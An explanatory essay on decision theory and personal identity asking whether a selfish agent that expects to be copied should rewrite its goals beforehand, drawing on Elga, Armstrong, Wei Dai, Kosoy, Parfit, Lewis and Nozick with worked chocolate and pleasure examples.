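# Should a selfish agent change its goals before it is copied?

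## What happens to a selfish agent's goals when it is copied?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of it assumes that whoever makes a plan on Sunday will be there to carry it out on Monday, and that nobody else will have an equal claim to be that person. Philosophers have invented many cases in which this assumption fails because a machine or a drug turns one agent into two or more, each with the original's memories and character. A selfish agent that knows it is about to be copied can expect the copies to be selfish too, each out for itself. Judged by the agent's current goals, that may be worse than having copies who look after one another. Some decision theorists conclude that the agent should change its goals before it is copied.

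### The timeline of a fork

A *fork* is an event in which one agent is replaced by two or more agents with its memories and character, or comes to exist alongside them. The *predecessor* is the single agent who exists before the fork and expects it. Every agent who exists afterwards is a *copy*, including the one who keeps the original body, if there is one. The term *copy* is meant to be neutral, because philosophers disagree about which of the copies, if any, the predecessor should think of as itself.

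Elga describes a simple case of copying in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers create a duplicate of him in a duplicate room. In the morning the two wake up in states that feel exactly alike. Al knows in advance that all this will happen.

On the evening before the copying, there is one Al, and he knows who he is. Both copies will inherit whatever he does to his own mind before he falls asleep. In the morning, two men remember going to bed as Al. Each knows that somebody in a matching room remembers it too, and neither can tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that each should be exactly as confident that he is Al as that he is the duplicate. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. On Elga's view, whoever wakes has learned nothing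 about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. That makes "tails, and I am the duplicate" nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". Tails was already nine times as likely as heads, so being Al and being the duplicate must have been equally likely to begin with. An opponent can object that the man who wakes remembers being Al and should trust his memory. Elga's general answer is that such a memory deserves no trust once the man knows that somebody else has it too and is wrong.

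Next, the two men find out which of them is Al, for example by reading the different numbers on their doors. Not every fork has all these stages. Copies who wake in a red room and a blue room, and already know which room was for whom, are never in doubt. Copies may also stay in doubt for good if nobody tells them which one they are.

A selfish agent can behave quite differently from one stage to the next without any change in its goal. In the case that gives Elga's paper its title, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon when his enemies send him a message. They tell him that they have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the battlestation, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Beforehand, Dr. Evil could have selfishly said that he didn't care what happened to duplicates. Now he must consider that he may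 be the duplicate, so the same selfishness gives him a reason to surrender.

### Goals that contain the word "me"

Identical agents need not want the same things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows why with the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things. If "my country" is replaced with the name of each nationalist's country, they no longer share a principle.

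A pronoun in a goal sets two agents at odds only when it refers to something different for each of them. Two copies of a French nationalist, both living in France, would agree about which country should win. But "me" always refers to something different for each agent. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, similarly observed that two agents can run the same program and still pursue different ends. Robert Miles, replying to Skalse, said this is because the code may use concepts like "me", which refer to whichever agent is running it.

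Replacing "I" with a name changes more than the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Perry believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to check his own cart only when he thought "I am making a mess." David Lewis imagined a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world except which of the two they are. Al and the duplicate are in much the same position on the morning after the fork. Each could know exactly what Al and the duplicate will get that day and still not know whether to be pleased, because he doesn't know which of them he is.

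Lewis's remedy was to let beliefs be about positions within a world as well as about whole worlds, and desires can be treated the same way. A goal is then a function *u*(*w*, *i*), which gives the value of *w*, a way the whole world might go, from the standpoint of an individual *i*. For a purely *selfish goal*, *u*(*w*, *i*) is the welfare of *i* in *w*, so the value changes with the judge. For an *impersonal goal*, the value is the same whoever is judging, so *u*(*w*, *i*) = *u*(*w*, *j*) for any two individuals *i* and *j*. A *copy-inclusive goal* counts the welfare of all the copies that came out of the fork, for example by adding it up, so the value is the same for any two of those copies, but not for a copy and a stranger. Armstrong describes an agent of this kind who wants a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, but does not mind whether she or her copy gets it.

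A choice about chocolate also shows the disagreement. Armstrong says it is not obvious that one copy would give up a chocolate so that another could have three. Suppose Al and the duplicate each know which one they are, and each is offered a choice between one chocolate for Al and none for the duplicate, or none for Al and three for the duplicate.

| Goal that both copies hold | Outcome Al prefers | Outcome the duplicate prefers |
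|---|---|---|
| "I should have as much chocolate as possible" | One for Al | Three for the duplicate |
| "Al should have as much chocolate as possible" | One for Al | One for Al |
| "We copies should have as much chocolate as possible" | Three for the duplicate | Three for the duplicate |
| "People should have as much chocolate as possible" | Three for the duplicate | Three for the duplicate |

Only the selfish goal divides Al and his duplicate. Although they are perfect copies and their goal is worded identically, they rank the outcomes in opposite order. They would still agree about some things, such as an outcome in which both get more. If the goal names Al instead, they agree, but oddly, the duplicate ends up working for Al against himself. This goal even counts as impersonal by the definition above, because it would favour Al no matter who held it.

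"Selfish" therefore describes the form of a goal and is not a criticism. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between reasons for acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason is agent-relative if it involves an essential reference back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. Under egoism, each person should promote their own welfare, so different people have different aims, whereas under utilitarianism everyone should promote welfare, no matter whose it is. Many admirable wishes are also selfish in this sense. For example, if a father wants to be the one who brings up his daughter, two copies of him would be in conflict over who does so, although they would agree that she should be happy. An unselfish goal, in turn, need not be admirable. Armstrong's list of agents who never quarrel with their copies includes one who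 cares only about increasing the number of paperclips.

How an agent comes to have a selfish goal affects when its copies' interests diverge. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, distinguishes three possible designs. An agent might value only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. Copies of this agent have separate perceptions, and so separate interests, from the moment they exist. Another agent might have a fixed, detailed description of the individual it should benefit. A description that mentions only memories and character fits both copies, but one that mentions a particular body fits at most one. An agent of the third kind starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. If Al and the duplicate were built this way, each would still care about both on the morning after the fork, because they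 have observed exactly the same things. This would last until they read the different numbers on their doors. A comment under Wei Dai's post compares the first-person pointer to a file offset, a number that marks a place in a computer's stored data. The same number marks different data on another computer.

### What the predecessor can change

Suppose that, the evening before, Al expects the copy in his own bed to choose between the two outcomes, and wants that copy to let the duplicate have the three chocolates. (Why a selfish man might want this is a separate question.) He can try to arrange this through *precommitment*, meaning any step taken now that fixes a later choice. Armstrong mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment, and tying oneself to the mast so as not to swim towards the sirens. These change the agent's circumstances, but an agent with access to its own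 workings could also change itself, by rewiring its motives or its decision algorithm.

Escrow changes what the copy does but not what it wants. Suppose Al leaves a large sum with a friend, who will give it away if the copy takes the chocolate. In the morning the copy wants the chocolate as much as ever, but leaves it alone because taking it would lose the money. The copy will still choose selfishly in any situation Al did not foresee.

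Al could instead change how his copies decide. He might train himself to carry out whatever plan he would have made the night before, even if it doesn't suit him at the time. Each copy would then still want the chocolate for himself, but the copy with the choice would give it up. This rule covers far more cases than a deposit does, because nobody has to list them in advance.

Or he could change the goals themselves, so that each copy cares about the other's chocolate as much as its own. A deliberate change of this kind is a *rewrite*. It needs no deposit and no loyalty to old plans, because the copy that gives up the chocolate is doing what it wants. It also has the widest reach, since it will affect every later dealing between the copies, including those in which the predecessor would have preferred them to keep their original goals. Anyone who argues for a rewrite has to show that such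 a broad change is worth making when a deposit or a better rule might have been enough.

Whichever of these Al chooses, he has to do it before he is copied. Armstrong illustrates this with Sleeping Beauty, a character in a well-known puzzle. Experimenters wake her on Monday and, if a coin lands tails, erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. On Sunday she can make a commitment that binds both of her later selves, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will not remember the commitment.

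### Three rules for choosing

How selfish copies will act if nobody changes their goals depends on their decision rule, and decision theorists disagree about which rule is correct. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, and give no weight to whether the act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. A causal decision theorist facing a copy of herself treats the copy's choice as something she cannot influence, even if she is certain that it will match her own.

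An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. She considers both the act's effects and the evidence her choice gives about what similar agents will do.

Under Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations, even if a later observation makes another act look more profitable. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes what this means for an agent with copies: it should act as all of them at once for as long as it does not know which one it is.

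Newcomb's problem illustrates how these decision theories differ. In the version in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice cannot change the contents and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because she expects to get $1,000,000 if she does and $1,000 if she takes both. An updateless agent also takes only the opaque box, because that is the policy she would have chosen beforehand.

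The evidential and updateless agents choose differently when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about what is inside. The updateless agent still leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million.

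Cooper and colleagues also discuss a way of turning Newcomb's problem into something like a fork. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she cannot be sure when she chooses that she is not the simulation. If she thinks the two equally likely, even a causal decision theorist should take only the opaque box. Doing so would cause the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and would lose her $1,000 if she is the real agent, so the expected advantage is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. But this calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. If she is selfish in the sense above, and the predictor switches the simulation off once it has its answer, she will never receive the million as the simulation. She then has only the $1,000 she might lose to consider, so she takes both boxes.

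## Why would a selfish agent rewrite its goals before being copied?

The evening before he is copied, Al is not yet either of the two men who will wake up, and he may hope that things go well for both. Even if he is selfish, this gives him a reason to want one copy to be generous to the other.

In a comment under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes an egoist that knows it is about to be copied. After the copying, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. The egoist would like that copy to choose the 2 units, but if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself. Wei Dai concludes that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before it is copied.

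Suppose the egoist cares equally about its two future copies. It then gives each a *weight*, or share of its self-concern, of 0.5. If the copy with the choice keeps the 1 unit, the predecessor values the result at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If that copy gives the other 2 units, the predecessor values the result at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it prefers giving. (A predecessor that cared much more about the copy with the choice might prefer keeping.) But the copy with the choice gives itself all the weight, so keeping is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0. It also can't hope for a favour in return, because this is a *one-way transfer*, a choice in which one copy gives something up for another and gets nothing back.

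The rewrite leaves the generous copy worse off by a selfish standard. It ends up with nothing, but would have had 1 unit if the predecessor had left its goals alone. It won't regret giving, because it now cares about both copies, but that is an effect of the rewrite and can't also be the reason for it. Neither copy receives the predecessor's value of 1, since one gets 0 and the other gets 2. The example therefore gives the predecessor a reason to change its goals, but doesn't give a copy that is still selfish any reason to hand anything over.

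Wei Dai offered the example to a reader who had doubts about an earlier one, counterfactual mugging, in which a trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for some money. On heads, it gives her a much larger sum, but only if it expects that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, she would want to be someone who pays. But if she values only her own perceptions, she will refuse once she has seen tails, because she can no longer get the prize. The reader thought there might be no right answer. The copying example is easier to accept because the other copy exists and will get the 2 units, so nobody has to care about what might have been.

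### How much a rewrite gains

The same sum works for any fork. Let a policy be a full account of what every copy will do in each situation it might face. To value a policy, the predecessor multiplies each copy's welfare by that copy's weight and adds up the results:

*V*(policy) = *w*₁ × (welfare of copy 1) + *w*₂ × (welfare of copy 2) + …

The most that a rewrite can gain is then

*G* = *V*(best policy) − *V*(what selfish copies will do),

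where the best policy is the one the predecessor values most. In Wei Dai's example, *G* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *G* can never be negative, because whatever selfish copies would do is itself one of the possible policies. But it can easily be zero, as some variations on the example show.

| Choice open to one copy | Predecessor's value if it keeps | Predecessor's value if it gives | What a selfish copy does | Gain from a rewrite |
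|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 or give 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Keeps | 0.5 |
| Keep 1 or give 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Keeps | 0.1 |
| Keep 1 or give 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Keeps | 0 |
| Keep 2 or give 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Keeps | 0 |

A selfish copy always keeps what it could give to the other copy, but its predecessor objects only when the other copy would have gained more from the gift than the giver lost.

A copy-inclusive goal that adds up the pleasure of both copies secures the whole gain in every row. When the weights are equal and there are always two copies, the predecessor's value is half the total, so a copy that maximises the total ranks outcomes just as the predecessor would have. Such a copy doesn't give things away indiscriminately. It gives up 1 unit so that the other can have 2, but not 2 units so that the other can have 1.

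### What the argument assumes

Wei Dai's conclusion rests on five assumptions. The first is that the agent foresees being copied. If researchers copied Al without warning, two selfish men would wake up. The one with the choice might agree that Al would have wanted him to be generous, but he would have no selfish reason to change.

The predecessor must also care about more than one copy. Suppose that Al identifies only with the man who will wake up in his own bed, and that this man will have the choice. Keeping is then worth 1 to Al and giving is worth 0, so a selfish copy suits him. Armstrong mentions a much stranger kind of selfishness, in which someone regards himself at every moment as a different person whom he doesn't value at all. Such a person, Armstrong remarks, would quickly die but would not see this as a problem. He would have no reason to prepare his copies for anything. This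 assumption is the most open to dispute of the five, because people have only ever had one future, and ordinary selfishness doesn't settle whether someone with two would care about both.

A selfish agent has reason to rewrite its goals before being copied only if the copies' interests would otherwise diverge, as they do when each copy values only its own pleasure.

The argument also assumes that each copy will act on the goal it has at the time. If a copy would instead carry out the predecessor's plan, giving the other copy the 2 units while still wanting the 1 for itself, the predecessor could leave its goals as they were.

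Finally, the agent must be able to rewrite its goals. A computer program may be able to edit the part of itself that contains them. The nearest human equivalent is a resolution, such as a decision to go on a diet, which people often break. A resolution leaves the old desire in place, so the copy that wakes up with the choice will be tempted to break it. After a successful rewrite, that copy cares about both copies and has no motive to make itself selfish again, because the other copy would then lose the 2 units.

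The five assumptions don't rule out leaving the decision to the copies, who will know more, but what they learn in Wei Dai's example gives the predecessor no reason to do so. The predecessor already knows how much pleasure each act would produce and that one of the copies will have the choice. That copy learns only that it is the one with the choice, which changes whose pleasure it cares about but not how much pleasure it expects from each act. People often trust their later selves, as when a man of forty ignores a vow he made at nine never to eat olives. But that vow probably rested on a mistake about olives, and the predecessor has made no such mistake. If the copies do discover something useful, such as that one of them no longer enjoys chocolate, a copy-inclusive goal leaves them free to act on it, whereas a deposit that simply penalised keeping would not.

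### When the fork is uncertain and the rewrite has a cost

Now suppose that the fork will happen only with probability *p*, and that the rewrite has a cost *c*, measured in the same units as the pleasure. The cost might include effort, or the risk of a botched change that leaves the copies caring about neither of them. The predecessor pays *c* whether or not the fork happens, but gains 0.5 only if it does. The rewrite is therefore worth making when

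0.5*p* > *c*.

With a 10% chance of a fork, the predecessor should accept a loss of up to 0.05 units. That isn't much, but the example contains only one choice. If the copies would face *n* choices like it, the condition becomes 0.5*np* > *c*. With a 1% chance of a fork, the predecessor should accept a loss of up to 0.005 units if the copies would face one such choice, and up to 0.5 units if they would face a hundred.

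If the agent is never copied, a goal that covers only itself and its copies doesn't change its behavior, because it is the only one covered. It therefore loses at most *c* if it changes its goal and no fork happens. It doesn't have to become kinder to strangers either. In a betting problem discussed in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a Sleeping Beauty who is altruistic only towards her copies makes the same decisions as one who is altruistic towards everyone. A goal that covered everyone would be riskier for a selfish agent to adopt, because it would change how the agent treated other people even if it were never copied.

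An agent that can count on a warning may do better to wait. Suppose *p* and *c* are both 0.1. Rewriting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, so it is a mistake. If the agent waits until it knows the fork will happen, it loses *c* only when it will also benefit, and the expected value is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04. However, the warning may come too late or not at all.

### Why selfish copies become rivals

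Armstrong also considers selfish agents who follow causal decision theory. They value all their own future selves, but no other copies. Before it is copied, such an agent wants its copies to cooperate and to value one another equally, because that gives it the best expected outcome. But Armstrong argues that if the copies inherit its goal, causal decision theory guarantees that they will be rivals, which will probably leave them all worse off.

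The goal covers less after the fork than before. The predecessor's future divides into two branches, and the wish "may my future selves do well" covers both. Each copy has only its own branch ahead of it, so the same wish now leaves out the other copy. This is why Armstrong says the agent wants its future self to have different selfish values in order to preserve the same overall values. If Al wants his concern for both men to last through the night, he has to change the goal that expresses it.

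"Guarantees" is a little too strong, because selfish copies sometimes want the same thing. Whether rivalry harms all of them also depends on the choices they face. Suppose two selfish copies have 1 unit each, and each can give up its unit to provide the other with 2. Both would keep their 1 unit, when they could have had 2 each. In Wei Dai's one-way transfer, selfishness is good for the copy that has the choice, but bad for the other copy and bad by the predecessor's standard.

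Armstrong lists three ways to avoid the problem. The agent could use updateless decision theory, add precommitments to causal decision theory, or adopt a selfish goal that values all copies equally. Only the last has to involve a rewrite, so rivalry between copies doesn't by itself mean the agent must change its goals. But Armstrong says most selfish goals are unstable, meaning that an agent able to modify itself would change them, while many goals without a "me" in them are stable.

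An agent that stabilises its goals must also decide which version of them to keep. *Where do selfish values come from?* raises this question about an agent that starts out caring about everyone and narrows its concern with each observation. Wei Dai expects such an AI to freeze its values, making whatever it cares about at that moment a fixed goal. The timing would matter a great deal for an agent about to be copied. If Al were built this way and froze his values in the evening, they would cover both of the men who wake up the next day. If the two men froze theirs only after reading their door numbers, each would keep a goal that covered only himself.

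Wei Dai thinks a human might react differently and decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values at all. They could then rewind their values to what they were before the changes. If they rewound them to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai does not say whether freezing or rewinding is right.

### Is it irrational to leave the copies selfish?

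Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, goes further than Wei Dai or Armstrong. She holds that precommitting to care about one's copies is always sensible, and that not doing so is a failure of rationality. She was replying to Wei Dai, who had included selfish goals in a list of unsolved problems in decision theory. In Kosoy's own theory, even agents who care only about what they themselves observe will value all their coexisting copies alike. She accepts that conflict between copies might accurately describe human psychology, but thinks rational agents should be able to overcome it. Wei Dai was not persuaded that her approach had solved the problems, and still regarded most of them as wide open.

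Kosoy compares selfishness between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing future rewards that leads people to abandon their own plans. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and she can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 12. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the larger is worth 15/13, or about 1.15, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger is worth 15/3 = 5, so she takes the smaller one.

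An exponential discounter, who reduces the value of a reward by the same percentage for every day of delay, never changes her mind in this way, because the extra two days always reduce the larger reward by the same proportion, however far off both rewards are. According to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, Strotz found in 1955 that exponential discounters, and no other agents, have future selves who endorse their plans and carry them out. Experiments have repeatedly found that animals discount hyperbolically. Yet animals, especially humans, do make plans and follow them, so a conflict between earlier and later selves need not prevent an agent from carrying out a plan.

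Kosoy sees both cases as disagreements between copies of one agent, which exist at different times for the hyperbolic discounter and at the same time after a fork. She argues that rational agents should be able to resolve either disagreement through internal negotiation and become a single coherent agent.

The comparison fits the predecessor better than the copy that has to make the sacrifice. Like the hyperbolic discounter on day 0, the predecessor can foresee that somebody will later spoil its plan. But someone who resists temptation on day 10 will normally be there on day 12 to enjoy the larger reward, whereas the copy that gives up its 1 unit gets nothing for it. Negotiation is also difficult once the copies know their positions, because the transfer is one-way and the other copy has nothing to offer. They could reach an agreement earlier, while each still thought it had an even chance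 of being the one with the choice. A promise to give would then be worth 1 unit on average to each of them, compared with 0.5 for a promise to keep.

Kosoy's "always" is hard to defend. A rewrite isn't sensible if its expected downsides outweigh its expected benefits, or if the predecessor cares about only one of the copies. Conflict isn't irrational in itself, either, since two strangers can want different things without either making a mistake, and so can two selfish copies who never had a chance to commit themselves. Her charge of irrationality is more convincing against a predecessor who cares about both copies, knows the fork is coming and could rewrite its goals with almost no downside, but does nothing. It settles for an outcome it values at 0.5 when it could have had one it values at 1.

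## Which copies does a selfish agent care about beforehand?

The predecessor in Wei Dai's example cared equally about its two copies, so it wanted one to give the other 2 units instead of keeping 1. Now suppose it has a favourite. It gives weight *w* to the copy that will have the choice and 1 − *w* to the other, so keeping is worth *w* × 1 to it and giving is worth (1 − *w*) × 2. It wants the copy to give when

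2(1 − *w*) > *w*,

that is, when *w* is below two thirds. Put another way, the other copy has to count for more than half as much as the one with the choice. A predecessor with *w* = 0.6 still wants its favourite to give, because giving is worth 0.8 and keeping is worth 0.6. With *w* = 0.7, giving is worth 0.6 and keeping is worth 0.7, so a selfish copy suits it.

The threshold rises with the size of the gift. If the copy can keep *k* or give *g*, the predecessor wants it to give when *w* is below *g*/(*g* + *k*). The threshold is 0.75 if the copy can keep one chocolate or give three, but only about 0.55 if it can keep 1 unit or give 1.2.

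A predecessor that favours one copy also needs to rewrite its goals differently. If *w* = 0.6, it would rather its favourite kept 1 unit than gave the other copy 1.2, but a favourite that counted both copies equally would give the 1.2. To get exactly what it wants, the predecessor has to write its own weights into the new goal.

People with only one future never have to choose such weights. If selfishness is concern for whoever will be me, theories of personal identity are the obvious place to look for the weights, because they try to explain what makes a future person the same person as a present one.

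### What theories of identity suggest

If identity depends on the body, the man who wakes up in Al's bed is Al and the duplicate is somebody else. Al therefore gives the man in his bed a weight of 1 and the duplicate a weight of 0. If the man in his bed has the choice, Al wants him to keep the 1 unit. But if the duplicate has the choice, keeping is worth nothing to Al and giving is worth 2, so Al has more to gain from rewriting his goals than somebody who cares about both men. He wants the duplicate to be devoted to the man in his bed, but he doesn't want that man to look after the duplicate.

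In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit recounts Bernard Williams's argument for the bodily view. Suppose a man turns up whose memories and character continue those of Guy Fawkes, who has been dead for centuries. If two such men turned up, they couldn't both be Fawkes, although each would have as good a claim to be Fawkes as the single man. Williams held that nobody should assert an important judgment in one case and deny it in another unless the grounds for it differ in an important way. He concluded that even the single man isn't Fawkes, because he lacks Fawkes's body.

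The bodily view has a strange implication in Parfit's Branch-Line case, which Moore and Gottlieb retell in *Can you be selfish without a self?* A machine scans a traveller and builds a healthy copy on Mars, but damages the original body, which will die within a few days. A selfish traveller who held the bodily view and had to divide his savings beforehand would leave everything to the dying man. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. A traveller who agreed would leave most of the money to the copy, who will live for another forty years.

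On the psychological view, a future person is me if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits links us. Al's two copies start out equally linked to him, so the natural weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and he wants whichever copy faces the choice to give. Unequal weights could make sense if the duplicate came from an old scan and had none of Al's recent memories or plans. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argues that it can't be irrational to care less about a future self to whom one has weaker psychological connections.

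A stricter version of the psychological view adds that the chain must not branch. In Parfit's sketch of it, two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and neither is continuous with anyone else alive at the other's time. So if Al is copied, neither copy is Al. If he cares only about whoever will be him, he gives both copies a weight of zero and has no reason to rewrite his goals for their sake. But he has a strong reason to stop the fork, because he regards it as his own death. Armstrong finds this view mildly ridiculous but points out that the preferences it expresses are perfectly clear.

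In *Personal Identity through Time*, Robert Nozick (1981) says that whether a later person is Al depends partly on who else exists. The later person must be Al's closest continuer, meaning that he grew out of Al and resembles him closely enough, and more closely than anybody else does. If a duplicate is made of a man who is still alive and well, Nozick says the man carries on and the duplicate is not him. So Al's weights are again 1 for himself and 0 for the duplicate. But if Al were dying and a machine moved the patterns in his brain to a blank brain in another body, the new man could be Al, because nobody else would be a closer continuer.

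Ties are a problem for Nozick's view. Suppose a machine destroys Al's body and builds two equally good copies. Neither copy is the closest, so neither is Al. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)*, Al no longer exists, although he would have if only one copy had appeared. If closeness had a score, copies with 0.90 and 0.89 would get weights of 1 and 0, but two copies with 0.90 would both get 0. A predecessor facing a tie could therefore save his own life by having the machine leave a few memories out of one copy. Nozick considers requiring the closest copy to lead by a clear margin, but then the machine would just have to leave out more memories.

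| View of identity | Weight on the man in Al's bed | Weight on the duplicate | What Al wants if the man in his bed has the choice | What Al wants if the duplicate has the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | 1 | 0 | Keep 1 | Give 2 |
| Psychological continuity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Give 2 | Give 2 |
| Psychological continuity without branching | 0 | 0 | No preference | No preference |
| Closest continuer | 1 | 0 | Keep 1 | Give 2 |

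Nozick's theory also makes the weights depend on how long each copy lives. He imagines surgeons moving half of a sick person's brain into a new body while the old body lingers. He thinks the person can survive in the new body if the old one dies within a minute, but dies with the old body if it lasts three years. He admits it seems unfair for someone to be "doomed by an echo of his former self".

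### Surviving as two people

All these weights are based on the assumption that Al cares about a copy only if the copy will be him. Parfit rejects this assumption. In his main example, taken from David Wiggins, surgeons divide Parfit's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life.

Parfit argues that he would presumably survive if only one half of his brain were successfully transplanted, since people have survived the destruction of half their brain. It is hard to see how the success of the other transplant could stop him from surviving. But he can't be just one of the two resulting people, because nothing favours either of them. And he can't very well be both, because they could live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognise each other if they met.

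Parfit solves this by no longer asking which of the two people he is. He argues that his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and is unusual only because he has it to two people at once. He compares someone who regards the operation as death to a man who regards it as death to take a drug that could double his years of life. The operation also provides extra years, but the two people live them at the same time.

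If Parfit is right, Al can accept the non-branching account of identity and still care about both copies. Neither will be him, but this is no worse for him than if one of them were.

If each copy is as good as ordinary survival, Al could give each one all of his usual concern for himself instead of half, so the weights would add up to two rather than one. With weights of 1 and 1, keeping is worth 1 and giving is worth 2, so he still wants the copy to give. But a rewrite now gains 1 unit instead of 0.5, and if the fork has probability *p*, he should accept a loss of up to *p* instead of 0.5*p*. In his later paper, Parfit allows that someone might find division slightly worse than ordinary survival because it brings too much. He compares this to thinking that being married twice can't be quite as good as being married once, but says it would be absurd to claim that being married twice amounts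 to remaining single.

Prudence before a fork would then include planning for two lives. Parfit suggests that the original person could intend, as one of the resulting people, to continue his present career and, as the other, to try something new. A footnote adds that the person must be able to tell the two apart in advance, for instance as the left-hander and the right-hander, and must have reason to think that neither will change the mind he inherits. Someone torn between duty and desire can't resolve this by assigning duty to one copy and desire to the other, because the copy assigned to duty would be just as torn. Al has the same difficulty if he merely intends one of his copies to be generous, because that copy will inherit his selfishness along with the intention.

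Parfit's argument doesn't oblige Al to care about the duplicate. Al is mistaken if he neglects the duplicate because he thinks their relation lacks something that ordinary survival has, but he might make no such mistake and still not care. Parfit holds that the principle of self-interest has no force of its own and gets its appeal from two other principles: that people should do what will best achieve what they actually want, and that they should do what is best for everyone concerned. The first gives Al no reason to help a duplicate he doesn't care about. The second does give him a reason, but he has just as much reason to help a stranger.

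Moore and Gottlieb describe two positions that Parfit later considered. On the Moderate View, psychological connections give people a reason for special concern about their future selves, and Al has the same reason for concern about both copies. On the Extreme View, nothing gives anyone such a reason. Al should then care about his copies as much as he cares about other future people, and he would have no preference between the other copy getting the 2 units and a stranger getting them.

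David Lewis agreed with Parfit that mental continuity is what matters, but he thought this was compatible with the ordinary belief that identity matters. On his account, a person is a series of short-lived stages, and two people can share some of their stages, as two bus routes can share a stretch of road. So there are already two men on the evening before the fork, who look like one Al because they share all their stages so far, and each of them survives the fork in the ordinary sense.

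Parfit objected that the two beliefs still conflict. Before the fork, the first man's mind is continuous with the second man's later life as well as with his own. The second man's later life therefore gives the first man what matters in survival if mental continuity is what matters, but not if identity is, because that life belongs to someone else. Parfit also found it odd to count two people before the fork only because of what happens later. He compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

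Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers with a case in which one of the two men dies soon after the fork and the other lives for many years. Before the fork, the two men share one brain and think every thought together, so they can't selfishly want one thing for the first man and another for the second. Lewis concludes that the short-lived man could not have wished that he in particular would live on. The most ordinary wish available to them is "let us survive", which could mean "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis thinks the first, weaker wish is the important one. If the stronger wish were what mattered, its failure would be as bad for the long-lived man as for the other, since both men had it, but the long-lived man seems to have got what he wanted. Lewis also imagines insurance that records a client's mind from time to time and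 plays the latest recording into a fresh body after a fatal accident. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this has mainly the weaker wish.

Lewis's reply implies that a selfish agent can't favour one of its successors before it is copied. Al can want the man in his bed to do better than the duplicate, but both men have this wish, and it isn't selfish for the duplicate to have it.

Lewis writes about survival, not how well the survivors live. If his two wishes are extended to pleasure, neither amounts to a set of weights. "Let at least one of us do well" depends only on the better-off copy, who has 1 unit if the copy with the choice keeps it and 2 if that copy gives, so it favours giving. "Let all of us do well" depends only on the worse-off copy, who has nothing either way, so it favours neither option. The first wish becomes unattractive when there is more to share, because it ranks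 2 units for one copy and none for the other above 1.9 units for each. A predecessor who cared equally about both copies would much prefer 1.9 each.

### Identity as a pattern of caring

Parfit and Lewis both look for facts that would show whom it makes sense for a selfish person to care about. Armstrong instead treats a theory of identity as a description of whom an agent values. The agent cares about another individual's welfare if and only if the theory counts that individual as the same person as the agent. Someone who holds the bodily view, for example, values whoever will have their body. Because the theory only describes their concern, it can't justify it.

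Armstrong reaches this position by asking what an ordinary selfish person wants. Such a person expects their future selves to form a single line that changes slowly, and values the happiness of each of them. This goal is incomplete because it doesn't cover futures in which the line divides. People can extend it in many ways, all of which are equivalent in everyday life. Armstrong thinks it is pointless to argue about which extension is really selfish, even though the choice can affect which bets an agent accepts.

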